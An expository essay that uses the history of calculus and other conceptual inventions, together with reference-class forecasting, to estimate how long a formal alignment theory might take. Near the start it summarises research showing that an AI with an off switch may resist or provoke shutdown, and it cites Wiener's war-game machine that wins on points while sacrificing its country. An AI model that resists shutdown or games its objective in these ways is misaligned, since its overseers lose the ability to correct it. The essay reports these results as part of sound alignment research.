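# How long conceptual inventions such as calculus took, and what that says about how long alignment theory will take

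## What is a reference class, and what is being forecast about alignment theory?

AI alignment is the field of research on making artificial intelligence systems act on the values or intentions of the people they work for. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field (Burden, 2023), calls a system aligned if its behaviour follows the values of a particular party, which could be one person or all of humanity. In most of this work, researchers train particular models to behave well and test whether they do. Nobody has an alignment theory, which would be a more general, formal account of how to make capable AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, including systems that have not been built yet.

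Fragments of alignment theory exist, and one of them illustrates what "formal" means here. Suppose an AI system picks whichever action leads to the highest expected value of some number, its utility, and has an off switch. Burden summarises what Nate Soares and colleagues found in 2015 about how much utility the designers should assign to someone pressing the switch. If the utility is too low, the system has a reason to resist being shut down. If it is too high, the system has a reason to provoke people into pressing the switch. If it is set so that the system is indifferent, the system has a reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Nobody had to build the system to find this out. But the result only shows that the obvious designs fail. Alignment theory would have to supply a design that works, including for systems that don't have a well-defined utility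 function.

Researchers disagree about whether safe AI needs a theory of this kind, and some expect step-by-step improvements in ordinary engineering to be enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, ran a research programme on the view that people will need rigorous mathematical frameworks to understand what intelligence is and how to align it. Burden thinks the programme's main hurdle is how long such frameworks take to develop, because the mathematics will probably come too late if present training methods lead fairly directly to AI far beyond human ability. If safe AI does need such a theory, it would help to know how long similar theories usually take.

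### What would have to happen

"Alignment theory will take 40 years" could be a forecast of the year a working theory exists, the year experts accept it, or the year engineers can use it on real systems. These years can be far apart, since a correct theory might go unread for a decade, or experts might accept one that needs more computing power than anyone has. Experts might also accept a wrong theory, which in this field would be worse than having none because people would rely on it.

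Someone deciding whether to build a very capable system cares about when engineers will be able to use alignment theory. Histories of science mostly date when a theory first existed, because a manuscript or publication leaves a record. Durations taken from those histories therefore omit the time it takes to turn a theory on paper into one engineers can apply, and are too short for the safety question by that amount.

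One sort of thing people wait for is the answer to a posed problem, a question that someone has already stated precisely enough for others to check a proposed answer. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians knew exactly what a proof had to establish for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles produced one in the 1990s.

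A conceptual invention is the creation of new definitions and methods that make a whole range of questions answerable. Calculus is the usual example. Speed is distance divided by time, but at a single instant a falling stone covers no distance and no time passes, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Calculus gave speed at an instant a meaning by defining it as the limit of average speeds over shorter and shorter intervals. A stone falls about 5t² metres in t seconds, so its average speed between t and t + h seconds is 10t + 5h metres per second, which approaches 10t as h shrinks towards zero. Much the same reasoning gives the slope of a curve, and a related method gives the area under it.

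The waiting time for a posed problem is the number of years between its statement and its solution. Conceptual inventions don't have these two dates, since part of the work is finding out what the question was. At least for now, alignment theory looks more like a conceptual invention than like a posed problem such as Fermat's. "Reliably pursue intended goals" has no agreed formal meaning, so nobody could prove that a system does it. Some parts of alignment theory, such as the off-switch problem, do come close to being posed problems.

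### The curriculum committee

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, or how long the new case will take. The best-known example is a story about a school textbook.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox said that about 40 percent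 of them never finished, and that he could not think of any that finished in less than seven years or took more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average compared with the others.

Fox had known all of this when he wrote down his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

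The team at first took the inside view, forecasting from details of its own case such as the number of chapters planned and the time the first two had taken. Fox's answer took the outside view, which forecasts from a reference class. Kahneman calls the result a baseline prediction, the one you would make about a case if you knew only its category. The forecaster then adjusts it for whatever else is known, which here was that the team was slightly worse than most. Fox's survey was informal, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of this forecast "surely a fluke". He claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen class, gives a roughly right forecast and can show when the inside view is far off.

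Fox supplied both a chance of never finishing and a duration for those who did finish. Histories of great inventions tend to list only successes, so they can supply the duration but not the chance of failure. Kahneman's story is also slightly inconsistent about when the count starts. He had asked how much longer the other teams needed from the same stage, yet he writes that nobody wanted to invest "six more years", which fits seven years counted from the beginning. The choice of starting point changes the duration by only one year for the textbook, but by half a century for alignment theory, whose beginning one could place in 1960 or in 2015.

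Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the idea into a procedure. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps: find a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and place the new project in that distribution. In a class of 172 completed road projects, 80 percent went over budget by 32 percent or less, so a planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of an overrun budgets £132 million for a road estimated at £100 million. The procedure was first used in practice in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated about £320 million, but based on the reference class, an 80 percent chance of staying within budget required £400 million. According to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), Flyvbjerg's database of over 16,000 projects shows that 8.5 percent meet their initial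 estimates of cost and time, and only 0.5 percent also deliver the expected benefits.

Roads have plenty of precedents, but Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Forecasters have still tried it on such technologies. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) report in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* that nobody has run a fleet of fusion power plants, so the British fusion programme STEP builds a mixed class from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. They grant that risks in one of these fields may not carry over to another, but call the method the only pragmatic one available.

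Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues go further in *The Uniqueness Trap* and say that unique projects do not exist. They asked the managers of 219 IT projects how unique their projects were. For each of the 59 projects that scored seven or more out of ten, they found a similar one that the same organisation or industry had already carried out. One manager had given a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package, because it was the first in the Czech Republic, although his company had already installed the package in nearly 1,000 other places. This is good evidence about IT projects, but a new branch of mathematics does not have so many close precedents. Their other example is more relevant here. In 2004 a Swedish official needed a cost estimate for decommissioning nuclear plants, which no country had yet done as a programme. He used the overruns on roads and railways as a lower bound,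 assuming that the nuclear risk would be higher. A reference class that doesn't match can still give a lower bound if there is a good reason to think the new case is harder.

### One case, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and no fact about the case alone settles which frequency to use. More data would not remove this difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and in 1949 Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable data.

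Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, repeat an example in which the advice doesn't determine which class to use. At a rodeo, 99 percent of all spectators got in without paying, but only 33 percent of the Canadians and 10 percent of the boy scouts did. The task is to estimate the probability that Alfred, a spectator who is a Canadian former boy scout, didn't pay. The narrowest class, Canadian former boy scouts, contains only Alfred, and neither of the next two, Canadians and boy scouts, contains the other. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only the view that probabilities are frequencies but also rival accounts of probability, except those that avoid it by giving no real guidance about what to believe.

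Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is smaller for someone who makes many predictions, such as a hospital estimating which patients will need to come back. If two statistical models disagree about a large group of patients, the hospital can use that group as a reference class, compare both models' predictions with the outcomes, and find that at least one model is wrong. It can't run this test on a single prediction.

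Alignment theory is a single prediction. It belongs with the open problems of mathematics, with the conceptual inventions, with the attempts to make a dangerous technology safe, and with the research programmes that a handful of outsiders started, many of which came to nothing. There is no reason to expect the same waiting time from all of these. The narrowest class, formal theories of how to control machines more capable than their makers, has one member. A forecaster can argue for one class over another by explaining what makes such problems slow, but that explanation rests on the details of the case, so some of the inside view comes back in. (How far to trust the outside view in such a situation is itself in dispute.)

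### Setting the clock

Comparing inventions requires the same dates for each. Four milestones serve for every episode:

1. Someone states the first problem of the kind.
2. Several people begin sustained work.
3. The method reaches a working core: it gives correct answers across many problems, whether or not anyone has justified it.
4. The method gets a rigorous foundation, meaning definitions and proofs that explain why it works.

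A working theory of alignment would correspond to the working core of a mathematical invention. It is less clear that this would be enough for alignment than for most mathematics. A surveyor using an unjustified method finds out when the answer is wrong and can try again, but the people in charge of a very capable AI system may not get a second attempt.

The hazard rate is the chance that an open problem is solved in the next year, and the half-life is the time it takes for half of a set of open problems to be solved. With a constant hazard rate of 2 percent, the half-life is about 34 years, and a problem's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved. Under the Lindy rule, older problems are less likely to be solved soon, because something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting t more. The usual formula for the chance of lasting another s years is t/(t + s). A problem that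 has been open for 50 years then has about a 2 percent chance of being solved in the next year, and one that has been open for 100 years has about a 1 percent chance.

Calendar years also don't measure how many people were working. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, so ten people working full-time for three years put in 30 person-years. The speed-up factor is the number of years of research at the earlier pace that now get done in one calendar year, because of AI or because the field has grown. At a factor of five, two calendar years produce as much research as ten years did before.

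The earliest serious candidate for the start of work on alignment theory is 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture on machines that learn. Wiener pointed out that checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He then imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may well win on points and sacrifice the country. He added that people may come to understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. The lecture states the problem recognisably, so it meets the first milestone. But hardly anyone took the problem up as a research topic, and Burden describes nearly all thought on the subject before 2000 as speculative.

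The next candidate for a starting point is 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length text, described the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the institute that later became MIRI in 2000. According to his announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), a first version circulated on 18 April 2001 after eight months of work. One weakness of this starting point is that Yudkowsky wrote the text alone, while the second milestone requires several people. Another is that he came to regard most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete. Still, Burden places the turn from speculation to more rigorous reasoning, with tools from decision theory and probability, in the same decade.

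A stricter reader could start counting from the mid-2010s. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, money and researchers followed, and the field began to organise around explicit research agendas. But people had already been working on the problem for over a decade, and several of the new agendas were about training and inspecting neural networks, which is not alignment theory in the sense used here.

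Later calculations date the effort from 2001, which makes it 25 years old in 2026. It would be 66 years old if dated from Wiener's article, or 11 if dated from 2015.

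## How long did calculus take to invent?

Greek geometers worked on special cases of the two main problems of calculus, finding slopes and areas, but mathematicians did not agree on its modern definitions until the nineteenth century. In *The Origins of the Infinitesimal Calculus* (1987), the historian Margaret Baron traces calculus to a "centuries-long struggle" with areas, volumes, tangents and arcs, as well as to Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who usually get the credit. How long calculus took to invent depends on how much of that struggle counts as part of the invention.

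### One curve at a time

In the third century BC Archimedes found the area of a parabolic segment, the region between a parabola and a straight line that cuts across it. For example, the parabola y = x² and the line y = 1 meet at x = −1 and x = 1. Archimedes first drew a triangle inside the segment, with two corners at the meeting points and the third where the parabola runs parallel to the line, here (0, 0). This triangle has area 1. He then drew a triangle in the same way in each of the two smaller segments left uncovered. Each new triangle has 1/8 the area of the first, which readers can check in GeoGebra's *Parabolic segment area*, so the pair adds 1/4. The next four triangles together add 1/16, and so on.

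A modern student would add up the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... and get 4/3. Archimedes never added infinitely many things. Shores (2014), in *Quadrature of the Parabola, Proposition 23*, reproduces the step he used instead, which is about a finite sum. A quarter plus a third of a quarter is a third, so any term of the series plus a third of itself equals a third of the term before it. If z is the last term and one adds an extra z/3, the sum collapses from the end until only 1 + 1/3 is left:

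1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... + z + z/3 = 4/3

The total area of the triangles therefore always falls short of 4/3 by exactly z/3. If the segment's area were larger than 4/3, the total would eventually pass 4/3, since the triangles fill the segment as closely as we like, but it never does. If the segment's area were smaller than 4/3, z/3 would eventually be less than the difference, and the triangles would have more area than the segment they lie inside, which is impossible. So the segment's area must be exactly 4/3. The Mathematical Association of America's page *Archimedes' Quadrature of the Parabola* classes this as the method of exhaustion, a style of proof that goes back to Eudoxus in the fourth century BC.

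The proof is rigorous even by present standards, but it depends on the ratio 1/8, which is a property of parabolas. On the curve y = x³ between 0 and 1, the first two new triangles have about 11.1 and 11.6 percent of the area of the original one, and the proportions vary between pieces, so there is no simple series to add. Archimedes had another proof, which balances triangles and trapezia on a lever, but the propositions that Ohio State University lists from his treatise show that it also starts from properties of the parabola. Nearly 1,900 years later, the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat wondered why Archimedes had used such a series nowhere else. One possible reason, he wrote, was that the device "can only with difficulty be applied to other cases". *A Source Book in Mathematics, 1200-1800* (Struik, 1969) contains translations of Fermat's text and most of the other seventeenth-century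 texts discussed below.

### Lines, rectangles and a vanishing e

Bonaventura Cavalieri, a professor at Bologna, published what Struik calls a first textbook of integration methods in 1635. He treated an area as made up of parallel line segments, which he called indivisibles, and argued that two figures with the same width at every height have the same area. This gave answers for many figures at once, but careless use of the method could also lead to false results, as Cavalieri himself showed in a letter to his younger friend Evangelista Torricelli. Suppose a vertical line from the peak of an off-centre triangle splits it into a narrow part and a wide part. Every horizontal line meets the two sloping sides at the same height, so every vertical segment in the narrow part has a partner of equal length in the wide part. If an area is nothing but its segments, the two parts must have equal areas,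 which is false because they have the same height but different widths.

Cavalieri replied by comparing the segments to threads in a fabric, with more threads in the wide part. This in effect gave each line a small width, but he didn't develop the idea.

Fermat did use widths. To find the area under y = x² from 0 to a, he cut the interval at the points a, ar, ar², ar³ and so on, where r is a little less than 1, and put a rectangle on each piece. The first rectangle has width a(1 − r) and height a², and each rectangle after that has r³ times the area of the one before. The rectangles add up to

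a³(1 − r)/(1 − r³) = a³/(1 + r + r²)

and as r approaches 1 this approaches a³/3. The same calculation works for every power of x, including fractional and negative ones, except for y = 1/x. Fermat had done this by about 1640. Archimedes' argument had covered one curve, while Fermat's covered an infinite family with a single gap in it.

His method for finding maxima is older. In a letter of 1636 Fermat said he had shown it to a friend about seven years before, from which Giusti (2009), in *Les méthodes des maxima et minima de Fermat*, concludes that he had it by 1629. His standard example is to cut a line of length b into two parts so that the product of the parts is as large as possible. Call one part a, so that the product is a(b − a). Now change a slightly, to a + e. The product changes by

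be − 2ae − e²

Near a maximum, a small change e in a barely changes the product, so Fermat treated the difference between the old and new products as roughly zero, or in his word "adequated" them. Dividing the difference by e left b − 2a − e. He then dropped the remaining e and got b = 2a, so the line should be cut in the middle.

The answer is right, but the method divides by e, which is allowed only if e is not zero, and then strikes e out, which seems allowed only if e is zero. Giusti notes that Fermat did not justify the rule in the text he sent to René Descartes. Descartes at first told their go-between, Marin Mersenne, that Fermat should think his papers out more carefully. According to Monks, in *Fermat's Method for Finding Maxima and Minima*, Descartes later called the method very good.

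Historians still disagree about what Fermat thought e was. One of his explanations avoids the question. For any product below the maximum, there are two places to cut the line, at distances A and E from one end, and algebra shows that A + E = b. As the product rises, the two places move together, and at the maximum they coincide, so 2A = b. This makes the method ordinary algebra, and some historians think it was never anything else. Katz, Schaps and Shnider (2012), in *Almost Equal*, point out that Fermat also applied the method to the path of a refracted light ray and to the cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. The cycloid has no polynomial equation for the algebra to work on. They conclude that, at least in these cases, he thought of e as infinitely small. If they are right, he was using a kind of number that nobody defined for another three centuries.

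Fermat's method was easy to apply to polynomials, because every term left after cancelling contains e and can be divided by it. According to the University of Florence's *Fermat's rule for maxima and minima*, roots in the expression are enough to make the procedure unworkable. Fermat wrote a supplement on such cases, but it required extra steps to remove the roots.

### What Newton and Leibniz added

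By the early 1660s, mathematicians could find tangents and areas for many curves. Grabiner (1983) says in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?* that Newton and Leibniz then replaced particular tricks with general concepts, invented a notation that made the methods easy to carry out, and clearly recognized that finding tangents and finding areas are inverse operations.

Newton got there first. In the priority dispute of his old age he cited papers from 1664 to 1666 that were still in his possession, and an account published by The Newton Project mentions one, dated 13 November 1665, which sets out a rule for finding fluxions, his name for rates of change. Newton had an obvious interest in early dates, but his biographer Richard Westfall also dates the work that led to the inverse relation from the spring of 1665, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Isaac Newton on Mathematical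 Certainty and Method*. Newton also learned to rewrite awkward expressions as infinite series and find their areas term by term. Dividing 1 by 1 + x gives 1 − x + x² − x³ + ..., and the area under that is x − x²/2 + x³/3 − x⁴/4 + ..., which fills the gap that Fermat's method had left at 1/x. (Nicolas Mercator was the first to publish this particular series, in 1668.)

Leibniz worked out his version in Paris between 1672 and 1676. The signs ∫ and d first appear in a manuscript of October 1675, and the first printed account followed in 1684. For a quantity x, dx stands for a small difference in x, and the 1684 paper gives rules for the differences of sums, products, quotients, powers and roots. The rule for products is d(xv) = x dv + v dx. Multiplying out (x + dx)(v + dv) also gives the term dx dv, and Struik remarks that Leibniz didn't explain why he dropped it. This is the same unjustified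 step that Fermat took, but Leibniz's rule includes it, so people using the calculus no longer had to perform it themselves.

The title of the paper boasts that fractions and irrational quantities are no obstacle, and Leibniz proved the point with refraction. Light travels from a point at height c above the surface of some water to a point at depth k below it, and the two points are a horizontal distance p apart. If the ray crosses the surface at a horizontal distance x from the lower point, and r and h measure the resistance of water and air, the quantity to be made as small as possible is

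h√(c² + (p − x)²) + r√(k² + x²)

The rule for roots gives the law of refraction in one line of working: h(p − x)/f = rx/g, where f and g are the lengths of the two parts of the path. Leibniz wrote that other learned men had sought in many devious ways what his calculus did "as by magic".

The inverse relation between tangents and areas is easiest to see on the curve y = x². Let z be the area under it from 0 to x. If x increases by a small amount dx, the area grows by a thin strip of height x² and width dx, so dz = x² dx. Finding the area now means finding the quantity whose difference is x² dx. Since d(x³) = 3x² dx by the rule for powers, the area is x³/3. Fermat needed infinitely many rectangles to get this result. For y = √x, the same reasoning gives (2/3)x^(3/2), again in one line. Every rule for tangents can be reversed in this way to give a rule for areas.

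Newton and Leibniz weren't the first to notice the connection between tangents and areas. James Gregory published a geometric version in 1668, and Isaac Barrow, who taught at Cambridge when Newton was a student there, published another in 1670. Barrow proved the two directions as separate theorems about figures, and readers have to study the figures to see how the theorems are related. In Leibniz's notation, ∫ and d undo each other as visibly as squaring and taking a square root. The notation also resolves Cavalieri's paradox. Leibniz at first wrote the area as ∫y, a sum of lines, and then changed it to ∫y dx, which gives each line a width.

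Calculus first appeared in print in the 1680s, but Newton didn't publish a full account of his method until 1704. Guicciardini (2021) established in *David Gregory's Methodus fluxionum* that the first systematic presentation of Newton's method by anyone else was a manuscript the mathematician David Gregory wrote in Oxford in 1694. So for most of the 30 years after 1665, hardly anyone but Newton could use his method.

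### Why not 1,500 years earlier?

Archimedes was as able as any seventeenth-century mathematician, and he had rigorous proofs, which Fermat and Leibniz didn't, but he lacked symbolic algebra. For Euclid, the rule x(y + z) = xy + xz was a theorem about rectangles. UC Irvine's *Analytic Geometry and Calculus* calls the slow change from geometry to algebra one of the great revolutions in mathematics. In 1591 François Viète began to use letters for known as well as unknown quantities. Without that step, nobody could write down "any expression in a", replace a with a + e and compare the two. Fermat wrote that he arrived at his method while studying Viète's theory of equations.

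Coordinate geometry came next. Descartes published it in 1637, and Fermat developed his own version at about the same time, though it stayed in letters and manuscripts until 1679. A Greek geometer knew a parabola as a slice of a cone and a spiral as the path of a moving point, and had no reason to expect one method to fit both. Coordinate geometry turns curves into equations, so a rule for handling equations applies to every curve that has one. Newton learned the subject from a Latin edition of Descartes, and he found his series while studying John Wallis's book on infinite sums, which appeared in the 1650s. His two years of discovery began within 30 years of when Descartes published.

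One episode suggests that a good idea doesn't get far without these tools. In the fourteenth century the French scholar Nicole Oresme drew a graph of a body's speed against time and argued that the area under it gives the distance travelled. Course notes from Clark University call this the fundamental theorem of calculus, almost 300 years before most of the rest of calculus. That is generous, because Oresme could only calculate the areas of simple figures such as triangles. But he had the central insight. Because there was no way to calculate with other curves, little came of it until Galileo used the same diagram for falling bodies.

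Demand had grown as well. Navigators and astronomers wanted accurate clocks, which led the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens to look for a pendulum whose wide swings take the same time as its narrow ones. In his 1673 book, he showed that the weight has to move along a cycloid, which he arranged by letting the string wrap around metal cheeks of the same shape. To prove this, he needed tangents and curvatures that the ancients had never calculated. Planetary motion raised similar questions. It is hard to say how much this demand sped up the invention of calculus. Newton wrote most of the proofs in his *Principia* of 1687, on gravity and the planets, in classical geometric form, so even the greatest application of the period didn't strictly require the new notation.

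The mathematicians of Kerala, in south-west India, are a useful comparison because they had a strong demand from astronomy and different tools. Around 1400 Madhava of Sangamagrama found infinite series for the sine, the cosine and the arctangent, and one of them gives

π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...

Jyesthadeva's *Yuktibhasa*, a Malayalam text of about 1530, derives the series for π that Gregory and Leibniz found in the 1670s. It cuts a line into many small equal parts, expands a fraction into a series much as Mercator later did, and sums powers of whole numbers using the same result that Cavalieri and Fermat reached a century later.

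The historian George Gheverghese Joseph has argued that Jesuit missionaries, who were active in the region from the sixteenth century, could have carried this knowledge to Europe. Most historians think the Europeans found the series independently, since nobody has produced a translation, a letter or a borrowed example, and the European results have a traceable history of their own. Most also don't call the Kerala work calculus, because it deals with circles and the quantities astronomers needed from them, and has no general procedure for finding the tangent or area of an arbitrary curve. Still, Madhava's school reached some of the hardest results without Viète's algebra or Descartes' coordinates, which shows that the prerequisites were less strict than the European story suggests. The school also worked for some two centuries without arriving at a general method, and a history that works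 backwards from Newton will tend to leave out an attempt like this.

Prerequisites are also much easier to identify afterwards. A forecaster in 1550 who knew all of Archimedes' work would have had no reason to think that progress in the study of curves depended on a shorthand for solving equations. Some prerequisites came out of the work on calculus itself. Fermat, for example, helped to create coordinate geometry while he was working on tangents.

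### A century and a half without foundations

In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley, soon to be a bishop, published *The Analyst*, an attack on mathematicians who found religion unreasonable. He told them to look at their own reasoning. To find the rate of change of x², they increased x by a small amount h and formed the ratio

((x + h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h

To find the derivative of x², mathematicians divided the change in x² by a small increment h, which gave 2x + h, and then set h to zero to get 2x. Berkeley objected that they had no right to divide by h if it was zero, or to drop it if it wasn't. He called such vanishing increments "ghosts of departed quantities". Fermat's method had relied on the same unjustified step a century earlier.

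Several leading mathematicians replied, but according to Grabiner none of the replies was fully adequate. Hardly anyone stopped work because of this. Eighteenth-century mathematicians used calculus to solve the equations for the vibrating string and the motion of the solar system, and they rewrote all of mechanics in terms of calculus.

One calculation by Leonhard Euler, from the 1730s, shows how they could be so careless and still be right. He wanted the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., the reciprocals of the squares. For a polynomial whose constant term is 1, the reciprocals of the roots add up to minus the coefficient of the linear term. Euler took the infinite series for sin x, divided it by x, wrote u for x² and got

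1 − u/6 + u²/120 − ... = 0

The roots are π², 4π², 9π² and so on, because those are the values of u where the sine is zero. If the rule for polynomials holds here too, 1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + ... = 1/6, and the sum Euler wanted is π²/6. He had no proof that the rule applies to infinite series. But π²/6 is about 1.6449, and anyone who added up enough terms could see the sum approaching that number.

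Grabiner gives two reasons why eighteenth-century mathematicians made so few mistakes. The functions they studied mostly came from physics or from power series and were well behaved, and people like Euler had a very good sense of which methods to trust. Easy checks, like the one Euler's sum allows, must have helped too. We can't count on any of these advantages in a theory of AI.

Rigour came late partly because few people cared about it, and partly because it depended on a well-developed algebra of inequalities. Interest grew when mathematicians began to earn their living as teachers instead of at royal courts, since a teacher has to explain what the basic terms mean. In 1784 Joseph-Louis Lagrange and his colleagues at the Berlin Academy offered a prize for a solution to the problem of foundations, but no entry satisfied him. Meanwhile, people who needed approximate answers had been learning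 to calculate how large their errors could be. Jean d'Alembert, for example, had found bounds on the error from cutting a series off after n terms. This work gave mathematicians the algebra they needed for foundations, though nobody had developed it for that purpose.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy put it to that use in his textbook of 1821 and its successors. Where d'Alembert had taken the number of terms as given and worked out the error, Cauchy let the reader choose the error first. In Berkeley's example, saying that the ratio has the limit 2x means that, for any tolerance the reader chooses, the ratio stays within that tolerance of 2x for all sufficiently small h other than zero. The ratio is 2x + h, so if the tolerance is 0.001, any nonzero h smaller than 0.001 will do. Berkeley's objection no longer applies because h never has to be zero. Areas got a similar definition, as limits of sums of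 rectangles. In a 1949 passage reprinted in the quotation collection *History of calculus*, the historian Carl Boyer observes that both definitions need only ordinary arithmetic and the concept of a limit, and that mathematicians took many centuries to realise this.

Cauchy's account still had gaps. He assumed that a sequence that keeps rising but stays below some bound has a limit, which depends on how numbers are defined. He also didn't distinguish between an infinite series that converges at each point separately and one that converges at the same rate everywhere. For example, the first n terms of the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + ... add up to xⁿ, a smooth curve between 0 and 1, but the full series is 0 for every x in that range below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1. A theorem in Cauchy's 1821 book, on the usual reading, rules out such a jump. Karl Weierstrass made the missing distinctions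 in his Berlin lectures around 1860, and he and his contemporaries, including Richard Dedekind, gave definitions of the real numbers.

These foundations did away with infinitely small quantities. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed that one could have kept them. He constructed a number system that contains the ordinary numbers and also numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. In this system one can divide by an infinitely small h, get 2x + h, and then round to the nearest ordinary number, 2x. Robinson had shown that Leibniz's way of reasoning was sound, about 280 years after Leibniz published it.

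*The Changing Concept of Change* (Grabiner, 1983) describes how mathematicians first used the derivative (the modern term for a rate of change), then discovered it, then developed it, and finally defined it.

### From two years to 2,200

The first of the four milestones is a stated problem, and someone had stated one of this kind by the time of Eudoxus, around 370 BC. Several people were working on it steadily by 1635, when Cavalieri published his book, although one could also start 20 years earlier with Johannes Kepler's study of the volumes of wine barrels. The working core was in Newton's notebooks by 1666 and in print from 1684. The rigorous foundation dates from 1821 if one accepts Cauchy's work despite its gaps, or from about 1860 if one doesn't.

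The longest duration these dates give is more than a thousand times the shortest, and neither is much use for forecasting. Newton's two years of intense work leave out everything he learned from Descartes and Wallis, while the 2,000 years after Eudoxus include many centuries in which hardly anyone worked on the problem. The span from Cavalieri to Leibniz is the easiest to defend as a comparison for alignment theory, because it runs from the start of sustained work by several people to a method that others could use. That span is 49 years, or 31 if an unpublished notebook counts as an invention.

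| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Newton begins work, 1664 | Newton has a general method, 1666 | 2 |
| Descartes publishes coordinate geometry, 1637 | Newton has a general method, 1666 | 29 |
| Cavalieri's textbook, 1635 | Leibniz's first paper, 1684 | 49 |
| Leibniz's first paper, 1684 | Cauchy's textbook, 1821 | 137 |
| Leibniz's first paper, 1684 | Robinson's infinitesimals, 1960s | about 280 |
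| Eudoxus, about 370 BC | Newton has a general method, 1666 | about 2,000 |
| Eudoxus, about 370 BC | Weierstrass's lectures, about 1860 | about 2,200 |

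## How long did comparable inventions take, and which cases are missing from the list?

Calculus took 49 years from Cavalieri's textbook to Leibniz's first paper, but one example isn't enough to tell whether that is typical. The ten other inventions below also required people to create new definitions before they could answer their questions. Most of the dates are publication dates, because other people can't use a method that hasn't been shared.

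### Ten more inventions

Probability theory grew out of a question about interrupted games. Two players put equal money into a pot, and the first to win three rounds takes it all. They have to stop when one has won two rounds and the other one. Luca Pacioli printed a similar problem in 1494 and shared the money in proportion to the rounds won, which would give the leader two-thirds here. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat looked instead at what could still happen. Two more rounds would settle the game, and their four possible results are equally likely. The leader takes the pot in three of them, so the leader should get three-quarters. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, date the general definition (favourable cases divided by all equally likely cases) from Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham De Moivre in 1718. Andrei Kolmogorov published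 the modern axioms in 1933, although his colleague Maurice Fréchet thought that all the ingredients had been available since 1909.

Non-Euclidean geometry came out of failed attempts to prove Euclid's assumption that, in effect, exactly one line through a point not on a given line runs parallel to it. Ptolemy tried to derive this from Euclid's other assumptions in the second century, and others kept trying. In 1733 Giovanni Saccheri supposed it was false and looked for a contradiction, and Johann Lambert did much the same in 1766. Nikolai Lobachevsky in 1829 and János Bolyai in 1832 accepted the consequences of rejecting the assumption and published a geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Eugenio Beltrami showed in 1868 that this geometry is free of contradictions if Euclid's is.

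Thermodynamics began with Sadi Carnot, who asked in 1824 how much work an engine can get out of heat. He found that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs, but he thought of heat as a fluid that passes through the engine undiminished. In the 1840s James Joule and others showed that heat and work can be converted into each other. Rudolf Clausius reconciled the two findings in 1850 by showing that an engine turns part of the heat into work and has to pass the rest on to something colder. Between 400 and 300 kelvin, for example, it can turn at most a quarter of the heat into work. Clausius defined entropy, the quantity behind this limit, in 1865. *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, a forum post by a self-described amateur in economic history, starts earlier, with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, and counts over a century from there to the beginning of thermodynamics.

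Set theory compares the sizes of infinite collections. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number n can be paired with 2n. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that the whole numbers cannot be paired this way with the points on a line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Early Development of Set Theory* covers roughly 1850 to 1908. Bernard Bolzano's book on the paradoxes of the infinite came out in 1851, and Cantor and Richard Dedekind were in touch from 1872. MacTutor's *A history of set theory* describes 1874 to 1884 as Cantor's great decade. Around 1900 mathematicians found contradictions in the theory, and in 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms that avoid the known ones.

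General relativity is Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 he noticed that someone in free fall feels no weight, and began looking for a theory in which gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. By 1912 he was working with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, and Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström were publishing rival theories. Einstein had the final equations in November 1915. In 1952 Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat proved, as physicists had assumed, that if you know the state of space at one time, the equations determine what happens next, at least for a while.

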